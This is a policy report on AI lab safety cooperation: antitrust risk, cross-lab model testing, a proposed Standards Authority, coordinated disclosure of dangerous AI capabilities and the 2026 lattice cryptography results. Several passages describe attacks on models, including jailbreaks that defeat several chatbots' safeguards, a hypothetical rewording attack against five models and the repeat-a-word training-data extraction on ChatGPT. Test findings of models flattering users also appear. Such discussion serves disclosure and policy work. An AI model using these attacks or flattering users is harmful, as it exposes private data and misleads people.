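| Exchange test results on released models | Low | Customers can already use the models, so the results reveal little about future plans |
| Exchange test results on unreleased models | Moderate | The results may show a rival what is coming and when |
| Agree that no model may launch until it passes a common test | Higher | The test may protect the public, but it can also delay a competitor |
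| Agree to delay models or slow research | Highest | A court may call this a restriction of output and refuse to weigh the safety benefit |

Sharing the warnings at the top of the table has some official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats their statement as a useful model for AI, but notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their pace or release dates.

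Companies have lacked more general guidance since December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in 2026 but had not issued one by the summer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. A March 2026 article in Lawfare suggested that the agencies reissue guidance and state that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would take little effort and cover most of what the FMF does.

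### The argument over a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on developers to jointly slow the improvement of frontier models. He wrote that some of the necessary coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support, and a footnote mentioned "waivers of antitrust restrictions". A few days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not believe they needed a waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* suggests that the talks concerned cooperation on safety rather than a broad agreement to slow down.

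Amodei and Lehane were therefore partly talking about different activities, and both could be right. Some disagreement remains, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company would not wait for a waiver. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have quoted both men in a suit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) agreed to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and executives who publicly hold the same opinion have not necessarily made one.

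Accounts of what the companies requested also differ. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's proposal as a narrow waiver for safety measures. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

Neither version impressed antitrust enforcers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from challengers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law was sufficient and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who previously held the post, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because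 the law doesn't prohibit it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The sceptics seem right about warnings, test results and joint research. Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. But its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs such as the four consumers, and only Congress can remove the risk of private lawsuits. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The exemption would cover much of what the FMF's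 members exchange, but not a pause. Bloomberg reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. At the start of December there were still no new AI laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column.

A waiver would matter most for a pause. A June 2026 article in Lawfare quotes a leading developer that expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", which is the assurance game described earlier. To reassure each other, the companies would have to share their plans and let others check them, and a court could treat that exchange as evidence of an illegal agreement.

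### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results in August. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards on their models so the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

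Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, behaved at least as well as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with simulated misuse, such as requests about weapons. All the models except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but some jailbreaks worked on them more often than on o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

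The results were useful because they included findings that embarrassed both OpenAI and Anthropic, and because each company had tried tests that the other had not designed. But the testers knew their own models much better than their rival's, so small differences between the scores mean little. The models were already on sale, which kept the antitrust risk low but meant the tests came too late to affect the decision to release them. The exercise did not show that the two companies trusted each other. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, while continuing to allow access for safety tests.

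Cross-testing attracted more interest after the incidents of 2026. In September Musk proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), and a binding agreement on cross-testing was reportedly under negotiation that month. If the companies have signed one, it isn't among the commitments the White House announced in December, which deal with outside auditors and internal controls.

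A rival company has the skill and computing power to test an AI system thoroughly, and a strong motive to find faults. But it also has a motive to exaggerate them, and testing before a launch would teach it a lot about a product it has to beat. A binding agreement could reduce some of these problems by specifying which staff may see the results, how long they must stay away from product work and who decides on publication. If the agreement included a right to publish, testers would have less reason to fear, as DeepMind reportedly did, that describing a rival's flaws would look like an attack.

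### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a permanent body. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that the three companies were working on an idea from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In July, Hassabis had called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power.

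Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order to provide it failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives its expected functions:

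- setting standards for testing models before release
- setting standards for reporting safety incidents
- certifying outside auditors

The companies based the new Authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel those that break the rules. FINRA's power depends heavily on the government, because federal law requires most firms that trade securities with the public to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has to approve most of its rules. By contrast, a company that disliked the new Authority's decision could resign and go on selling its AI models.

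The Supreme Court has exempted some stock exchange rules from antitrust law because the Securities and Exchange Commission oversaw them. A purely private Authority would lack such supervision, so it also could not rely on that exemption. The 2004 extension of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act might limit the damages the Authority faced, but only if it followed open and balanced procedures with a right of appeal. Even then, the extension protects the standards organisation, not the companies that take part.

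It is unclear how the Authority would divide the work with CAISI, the government's testing centre, which already examines models under voluntary agreements with developers. Aicentral counts more than 40 completed evaluations, many before release. The Authority could write general standards while CAISI runs tests that need classified information. If the two disagreed about a model, its developer might be tempted to cite whichever result it preferred. In mid-2026, three laboratory heads proposed bodies that could certify models and limit access to dangerous ones, but they disagreed on whether the government alone should have the final say, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency.

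In early December there was still no public sign that the Authority had launched. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), quoting the White House, reports that the signatories of September's White House accord promised to hire external auditors by the end of December and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Unless the Authority starts very soon, the companies will have chosen their auditors before it can certify any.

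Only three companies appear in the reported plan. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon belong to the FMF but are not named as founders. xAI belongs to neither group, nor do smaller developers such as Canada's Cohere or the Chinese companies that publish some of the strongest open-weight models.

### The case for an industry body and the case against

Engineers at the leading developers usually see a new kind of failure first and know which tests would catch it. An industry body could hire them at salaries few agencies can pay, and change a test as soon as models learned to pass it without being safe. It could also act when the government could not agree, as happened with the draft executive order. But industry can also be slow. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) set out to share information in July 2023, and its members took 20 months to sign an agreement.

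Critics worry more about whom such a body would serve. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised a related objection to Amodei's later proposals for legislation, arguing that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large laboratory can absorb but companies with many small custom models cannot.

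Companies have used private safety standards to shut out competitors before. In 1980 an American fire-safety association considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many states and cities adopted as law. Makers of steel pipe and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, and it failed by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that one of the companies that had recruited voters could be liable under antitrust law.

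Open-weight developers could lose in the same way. If the Authority required every developer to be able to withdraw a model, or to monitor how customers use it, the founders could comply with either rule for the models they host, but developers that publish weights could not. There would be a real safety argument for such a rule, but it would also remove the founders' cheapest competition. It would be fairer to limit the harm a model could do and let developers choose how to meet that limit. Some open-weight models would still fail, but only because of their measured risk.

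Supporters can reply that rules needn't burden small companies. In a post on X archived by The Code, someone apparently at Anthropic notes that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, exempts companies below a $500 million size threshold. The writer also favours slowing the very best models while leaving those catching up unconstrained. This reply addresses Gomez's objection better than it addresses worries about small models without safeguards.

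The harm the Authority could do to competition depends on whether outsiders rely on its certificates. If none do, companies that stay out lose little, but the Authority also can't stop them from releasing a dangerous model. If insurers, large customers or governments start to require certification, the Authority gains power over companies that had no say in the rules. FINRA's power is acceptable partly because a public agency can overrule it. Amodei himself wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

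## Passing dangerous findings to those who can act on them

The Frontier Model Forum's channel carries warnings only between members, so an outsider who finds a dangerous flaw cannot count on it. Outsiders who find flaws in ordinary software can use coordinated disclosure, which CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes as asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such reports since 1988.

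### How a software flaw gets fixed

Suppose a student finds a flaw in the software that runs a popular office printer. The student can tell the maker directly or ask for help from a coordinator, a trusted body that checks a finding and passes it to those who need it. With CERT/CC as coordinator, a typical case runs as follows:

1. The student sends CERT/CC a report.
2. CERT/CC tries to verify the flaw and decides whether to take the case. It may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy.
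3. CERT/CC contacts the maker and sets an embargo, an agreed period during which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it private.
4. The maker writes a repair and, if possible, passes it privately to other companies that use the same software in their products.
5. A week or two before publication, CERT/CC shows the maker and the student a draft of the public notice.
6. On the agreed date, they tell the public what is wrong and how to get the repair.

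If the maker never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn the other affected companies, sends the maker a reminder and then publishes. The student who found the problem can go public at any time, so the embargo holds only while they are willing to wait.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a disclosure deadline of 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days.

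| Situation | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days | 90 days |
| The maker repairs the flaw in time | Publishes on the agreed date | Publishes details 30 days after the repair |
| The repair will be slightly late | Can negotiate | Allows up to 14 more days if the maker commits to a date |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Will probably publish sooner | Allows 7 days |
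| The repair is unusually hard | Allows longer, for example if a technical standard has to change | Rarely makes exceptions: 10 in 2,103 cases |
| Who hears early | Trusted parties who can help, and some critical infrastructure at risk | Usually only the maker |

If Project Zero reports a flaw on 1 March, the software's maker has until 30 May to fix it. If the maker releases a fix on 1 May, Project Zero publishes the details on 31 May, which gives users a month to install it. If the maker does nothing, Project Zero publishes them on 30 May, while the flaw is still unfixed.

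This threat gives makers a reason to hurry. For over a decade, Google's researchers had let makers choose the date. Many repairs took more than six months, and some never came. As of July 2025, makers had met the deadline for 95.5% of Project Zero's 2,131 reported flaws. One company responded 40% faster than before, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are Project Zero's own figures, and few finders have Google's influence. Project Zero also admits that some makers have prioritised its reports over those without deadlines, so some of the improvement may have come from delaying repairs to flaws reported by other finders.

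Project Zero defends publishing unrepaired flaws by arguing that it usually reveals only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another way in. AI weakens this argument, since models such as GLM-5.3 can now do work that used to need an expert. But AI also makes long embargoes riskier, because attackers are more likely to find the same flaw while the maker is working on a fix.

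In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, giving the deadline but no technical details. Announcing the trial, Willis (2025) explained that a repair often sits with one company before another builds it into the product people use. With an early notice, the second company knows to ask for the repair. CERT/CC deals with this delay by telling more people about the flaw in confidence, which Project Zero avoids because it has seen such sharing cause leaks and slow repairs.

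### How finders and makers came to terms

In the 1990s, software companies often dismissed reported flaws as "theoretical" and told customers that the real threat was the hackers who found them. Goerzen and Coleman describe in *Hacking Security* how hackers responded. Some posted full details of flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which helped criminals but also let system administrators protect themselves. When a group called the Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice, a program for controlling Windows computers remotely with or without the user's consent, Microsoft blamed the hackers.

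By the early 2000s, companies including Microsoft were hiring hackers and writing disclosure policies with them. CERT/CC announced its 45-day rule in a message to Bugtraq in October 2000, promising publication "regardless of the existence or availability of patches" (CERT/CC, 2000). Goerzen and Coleman credit the hackers' pressure for much of the change. But the dot-com boom and government fears of an attack on infrastructure had made insecure software a more serious problem at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the pressure achieved alone.

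Under the compromise, makers got time to write a fix, and finders got public credit and a date after which they could publish. Makers at first called the practice "responsible disclosure", the term OpenAI borrowed for GPT-2. Many finders preferred "coordinated disclosure" because they did not accept that it was irresponsible to publish a flaw that a company had ignored.

### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

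*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a June 2024 proposal, adapts this procedure to dangerous abilities of AI models. It draws on interviews with 66 experts and focuses mainly on the United States. Reports would cover abilities such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, deceiving people and escaping human control.

Developers would report findings from their own tests, ideally because a law required them to. Outside evaluators, independent researchers, government testers and whistleblowers could report too. A coordinator would sort the reports and send each one to a working group led by the agency that knew the danger best. For attacks on infrastructure, this would be CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The groups would also include others who could act, such as companies that make DNA to order and could screen for new pathogens.

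The proposal favours a coordinator inside the US government and considers several agencies that could host it. The Bureau of Industry and Security already received some reports of this kind under an executive order from President Biden. CISA had experience passing warnings to private companies. The US AI Safety Institute had expertise in AI and was not a regulator, so companies might be less afraid to confide in it. The Department of Energy had classified facilities for testing models. The coordinator's office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

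The proposal also identifies four gaps in the arrangements of the time:

- **Evaluation.** Tests could miss dangerous abilities, and a test written for one company's model might not work on another's.
- **Reporting.** Companies feared leaks and penalties, and their employees lacked protection as whistleblowers. Checking a finding could itself be illegal, for example if it meant making a banned substance.
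- **Coordination.** No office had both the task and the resources to collect reports and pass them on.
- **Defence.** No agency was clearly responsible for newer dangers, such as models that deceive people or act on their own.

### What exists now

President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the new order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it provides for a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release and a clearing house for software vulnerabilities.

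The clearing house, Gold Eagle, collects software flaws that AI models have found, checks them and removes duplicates. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it publishes them through the platform that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure, and participation is voluntary. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts say that the government promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. Gold Eagle resembles the coordinator in the 2024 proposal but handles only the flaws that models find in other software. The proposed coordinator would also receive reports that a model had become good at finding such flaws.

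The pre-release review lets the government learn about a model's abilities, and developers may hand over the model up to 30 days before launch. But the review's rules are confidential, and neither side has to publish the results or even say that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If a new model could help someone attack a water company, the company won't hear about the risk unless officials or the developer choose to tell it.

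CAISI, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, November 2026) described it as having no permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, only slightly more than the proposal wanted for the coordinator alone. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Supporters think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Softening the findings would discourage outsiders from reporting flaws that embarrass a favoured company.

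In the United Kingdom, AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and tests models by agreement with developers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handles serious software flaws. In 2025 the two bodies encouraged developers to reward people who find ways around their models' safeguards. But AISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model or act on a warning, and Britain has no clearing house for reports of dangerous capabilities either.

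### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A software flaw is usually a mistake, and removing it leaves the rest of the program intact. A model's skill at finding security holes also helps the people who repair them, so its developer may have nothing to patch. The developer can restrict who uses the model, but everyone else still has to prepare for a less careful developer to have a similar one.

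A software embargo ends on a date the coordinator chooses to give the maker time to write a fix. When the finding is a dangerous AI capability, the deadline is instead set by when someone else builds or leaks a comparable model, and nobody knows when that will be. According to the 2024 proposal, defenders have extra time only while adversaries either don't know about the capability or can't get hold of it.

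Defenders are also harder to identify. The maker of a printer can repair its own software, but if a model makes impersonation by telephone much easier, the possible defenders include every bank and telephone company. Telling them all would amount to telling the public. The coordinator also has to judge how serious a report is. Security teams rate software flaws on an imperfect but widely used scale from 0 to 10. No similar scale exists for a claim that a model gives a novice "some help" with a pathogen. The proposal asked the government's standards institute or another body to develop a common language for such judgements.

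Flaws in an AI system's safeguards fit the software model better, though a fix may be only partial. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published their findings 90 days later, on 28 November. In their paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, they warned that blocking the prompt would not solve the underlying problem, which was that the model had memorised the data.

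### One flaw in five models

Suppose a university researcher discovers that one way of rewording forbidden requests defeats the safeguards of five models from different companies. Customers use four of the models through their developers' websites, and the fifth has open weights. Apart from the incident reports that some laws require developers to file, no routine procedure brings the five companies together. The researcher could approach several people.

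| Whom to tell | What they can do | Where the report can stall |
|---|---|---|
| The four developers that host their models | Filter such requests or retrain the model | The security team may not accept reports about model behaviour, or the company may suspend the researcher's account |
| The open-weight developer | Improve the next version | Existing copies keep the flaw |
| CERT/CC | Contact all five and propose a common date | It may decline the case |
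| CAISSI or AISI | Test the flaw and raise it with developers they know | Neither can make a developer respond |

A researcher would naturally start by writing to all five developers, but they may set incompatible conditions. One may pay for the report on condition that the researcher signs a non-disclosure agreement, which could prevent the researcher from warning the other four. CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal effect of such agreements before reporting a flaw. A member of the Frontier Model Forum could at least pass the warning to fellow members.

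CERT/CC is probably the best place to report a flaw that affects several companies' chatbots, because it has handled such a case before. In April 2025 it published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But it can decline a report, and it can't fix the flaw itself.

If each of the five developers has an 80% chance of fixing its model within a 90-day deadline, and the chances are independent, the probability that all five finish in time is only 33%. Even if each were as punctual as the makers that Project Zero deals with, the probability would be 79%. Publishing the rewording at the deadline would punish the slow developers, but it would also give attackers a method that works indefinitely on the open-weight copies. The researcher could instead publish the success rates and withhold the method. That would put some pressure on the developers,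 though less than Project Zero can apply, and a developer could answer that the claim was unproven.

### Protecting the people who report flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes a remedy for much of this. It calls for a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, with rules of conduct for researchers. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, not only conventional security holes, and promise not to take legal action against people who followed the rules. It also calls for shared infrastructure to send one report to every company the flaw might affect, which the researcher with five models lacks.

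Researchers need protection because testing a model's safeguards often breaks its terms of service. A company can close the account of someone who makes its model produce forbidden material, even if the person meant to report it. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear how far it covers research on a model's outputs. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting researchers who test AI systems for bias and other harms from copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks.

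France offers more protection for conventional flaws. According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, a 2016 law protects people who act in good faith and report a vulnerability only to the national cybersecurity agency. Someone who needs to warn several companies would have difficulty meeting that second condition.

Developers have reason to worry that a criminal caught misusing a model will claim to be a researcher. Rules of conduct help, because a company can check whether the person reported the flaw promptly, avoided other people's data and kept dangerous output private. The rules would not settle every case, but a promise that covers only researchers who followed them has little downside for an honest developer.

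Developers have adopted parts of the proposal, and some had begun before it appeared. Since 2024, Anthropic has paid outsiders for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous requests. In 2025, OpenAI offered rewards to selected applicants who could defeat its biology safeguards, but required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google started a separate reward programme for AI flaws the same year but excluded most jailbreaks, asking users to report them through its products instead. These programmes mostly pay for flaws that the company has asked for, and none passes reports on to competitors.

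### Anthropic as its own coordinator

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that seemed too good at hacking to sell to everyone. It gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws first. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

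Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Project Zero took about 11 years to report 2,131 flaws. More than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired at the time of the announcement, so Anthropic withheld the details and published hashes of some of its reports so that it could later prove it had them at the time.

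The 2024 proposal includes a very similar scenario. A developer discovers during training that its new model can break into critical infrastructure, and reports this to the government coordinator. CISA verifies the finding, and federal agencies work with the developer to repair the weaknesses. A year later, an adversary builds an equivalent model but achieves little with it. No such coordinator existed in April 2026, so Anthropic discussed its model with officials but decided itself which defenders would get access. Axios reported that CISA was not among them. Open-weight models now follow closed ones closely in hacking ability, so defenders may also have less than the year the scenario allows.

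Anthropic had good reasons to act alone. Only it could give others access to the model, and waiting for a public body would have taken time that defenders needed. President Trump did not sign the order for a clearing house until June.

But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in every decision. It chose which companies could secure their products first, including some of its investors and customers, and a smaller competitor left off the list had nowhere to appeal. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, and some people suspected OpenAI of this motive with GPT-2. That objection is weaker here because AISI tested the model independently and found a large improvement. The choice of companies is harder to defend. Whittlestone and Ovadya argued in 2019 that release decisions need established processes to be legitimate. An outside panel that chose the companies,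 or at least heard complaints from those left out, would have partly addressed that concern without delaying access for the first few.

Restricted access can also fail. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of people had used Mythos Preview without permission, through an Anthropic supplier's systems. Defenders with authorised access still had to write the repairs. Many important programs depend on a few volunteers, who can't handle thousands of new reports in 90 days, however carefully someone coordinates them. A deadline that gets a large company to act promptly could force these volunteers to either rush a repair or see the flaw published before they fix it. CERT/CC already adjusts its deadlines when a repair requires changes to a standard. The lattice cryptography results of late 2026 raised the same problem.

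## The cryptography findings of November and December 2026

Bank payments, private messages and software updates rely on encryption, which relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a quick solution to one of them, every product built on that problem has to switch to a different one, so a single company can't repair the damage. In 2026 Anthropic's models began to find weaknesses in the mathematics itself. The company, a group of academics, several individuals and three US agencies then had to decide what to say about results that few people could check.

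### HAWK and AES in July

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, is secure because splitting a huge number into its prime factors is very hard. A large enough quantum computer could do this quickly, though nobody has built one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore been choosing replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that should resist quantum computers. One candidate was HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine.

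On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key length. Experts had missed it in two rounds of review over two years. The model's work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to break, but restoring their intended security would have meant doubling the key size, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

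The model also improved an attack on AES, the standard cipher for scrambling data once two parties share a key. AES-128 processes data in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. The new attack on a seven-round version was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but still far from practical. Neither result affected any system in use.

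Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave the US government and industry partners advance copies, and posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list on the day it published. The designers withdrew HAWK from the standards process the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. This was about as easy as coordinated disclosure gets, because Anthropic knew whom to tell, nobody's data was at risk, and anyone could run the attack to check it. The AES result was harder to check. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct.

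Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thought the timing was fortunate because the world was already moving to new public-key methods, so AI could test them while designers were still choosing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic was more worried about what would come next, and asked how researchers should react if a model broke a system that people were using. It thought academics, governments and industry would have to answer that question together.

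### What Anthropic found in November

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers, so NIST based two of its post-quantum standards on these problems. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make them faster to compute with than unstructured lattices but may also give an attacker more to exploit.

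One paper described a way for a quantum computer to solve certain structured-lattice problems. The other three strengthened confidence in unstructured lattices, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

A panel of 21 cryptographers published its judgement the same day in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It found that the attack matters mainly for how security grows as the lattices get larger. Cryptographers had expected the work of an attack to grow roughly exponentially, so that doubling the size of each structured component, n, would about double the number of digits in the attacker's workload. With the new method, if the number of components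 stays fixed, the work grows like:

n^O(log n)

The number of digits then grows with the square of the logarithm of n, so going from n = 256 to n = 512 increases it by only about 27% instead of doubling it.

This is a serious theoretical result, but NIST's standards don't grow in that way. They keep n at 256 and add components to reach a higher security level. At the sizes in use, the new attack needs far more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already far out of reach. The review group estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives 2^1000 as the number of quantum bits the attacker's machine would need, whereas the group was counting operations, but nobody could carry out the attack on either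 reading.

The group expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether improvements will ever threaten real systems. Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in structured lattices over the long run. Even so, both advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, group member Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, pointed out that those who stopped would be left with methods such as RSA, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. The group also recommended choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and building systems that can switch schemes quickly.

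### A fortnight of partial knowledge

Anthropic had shared drafts with several of the group's members two weeks earlier. During those two weeks, the public learned that something existed well before learning what it was.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What the public could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic sends drafts to several cryptographers | Nothing |
| 20 November | Chris Peikert, a cryptographer, calls on AI companies to be more open about their attempts to break encryption | That researchers lacked information about what the models had tried |
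| 24 November | Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, repeats a rumour about factoring | That an expert believed AI companies were holding back something important |
| 27 November | Aaronson writes that a theoretical breakthrough is coming and won't endanger systems in use | That the coming result was not a practical attack |
| 28 November | An app developer posts a rumour that an AI company has cracked RSA, and Elon Musk replies that he has heard the same | Nothing reliable |
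| 29 November | An Anthropic engineer links to the review group's website | That cryptographers had formed a group to deal with broken encryption |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes its papers, and the review group its assessment | The result, with an independent judgement of it |
| 2 December | Three US agencies and a group of technology companies issue statements | That several companies had found weaknesses affecting systems in use |

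According to NPR, news of the finding reached researchers in the field after a workshop on lattices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in mid-November. Aaronson, who directs a quantum computing centre at the University of Texas, then wrote in a comment on his blog that he had heard "many, many rumors" of a fast way to factor large numbers. He did not know how much to believe them, but was "virtually certain" that the companies had one or more bombshells for cryptography. He has since crossed out the comment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026).

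Aaronson was right that a major result existed, but the one Anthropic published had nothing to do with factoring. The mistaken rumour about factoring was frightening because a fast factoring method would break RSA, and recent events made it plausible. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* describes leading cryptographers who were already worried in October, after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) adds that an Anthropic engineer had used Claude in September to help factor a 270-digit number. Claude had only organised the computing and had not discovered a new method, but a hurried reader could easily miss the difference.

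Musk wrote that he had heard the RSA claim "from a few people". Several people repeating the same rumour are no more reliable than one, so this would be good evidence only if each of them had learned it independently. The claim spread the day after Aaronson's more careful post of 27 November, which evidently did not reach everyone.

Steve Weis, who works on security at Anthropic, added to the confusion by sharing the website of a group that offered advice on "how to disclose a break" but had not yet named a break. When people took this for an announcement, he replied that it wasn't one and that the group was independent of Anthropic. Both statements were true, but an announcement did follow soon after, as some people had guessed.

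Members of Congress seem to have known little more than the public. Hours before the papers came out, two House Democrats, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal officials, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Anthropic had already shared its drafts with the government, but agencies do not automatically pass such warnings on to the legislators who oversee them.

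### Outside review and public silence

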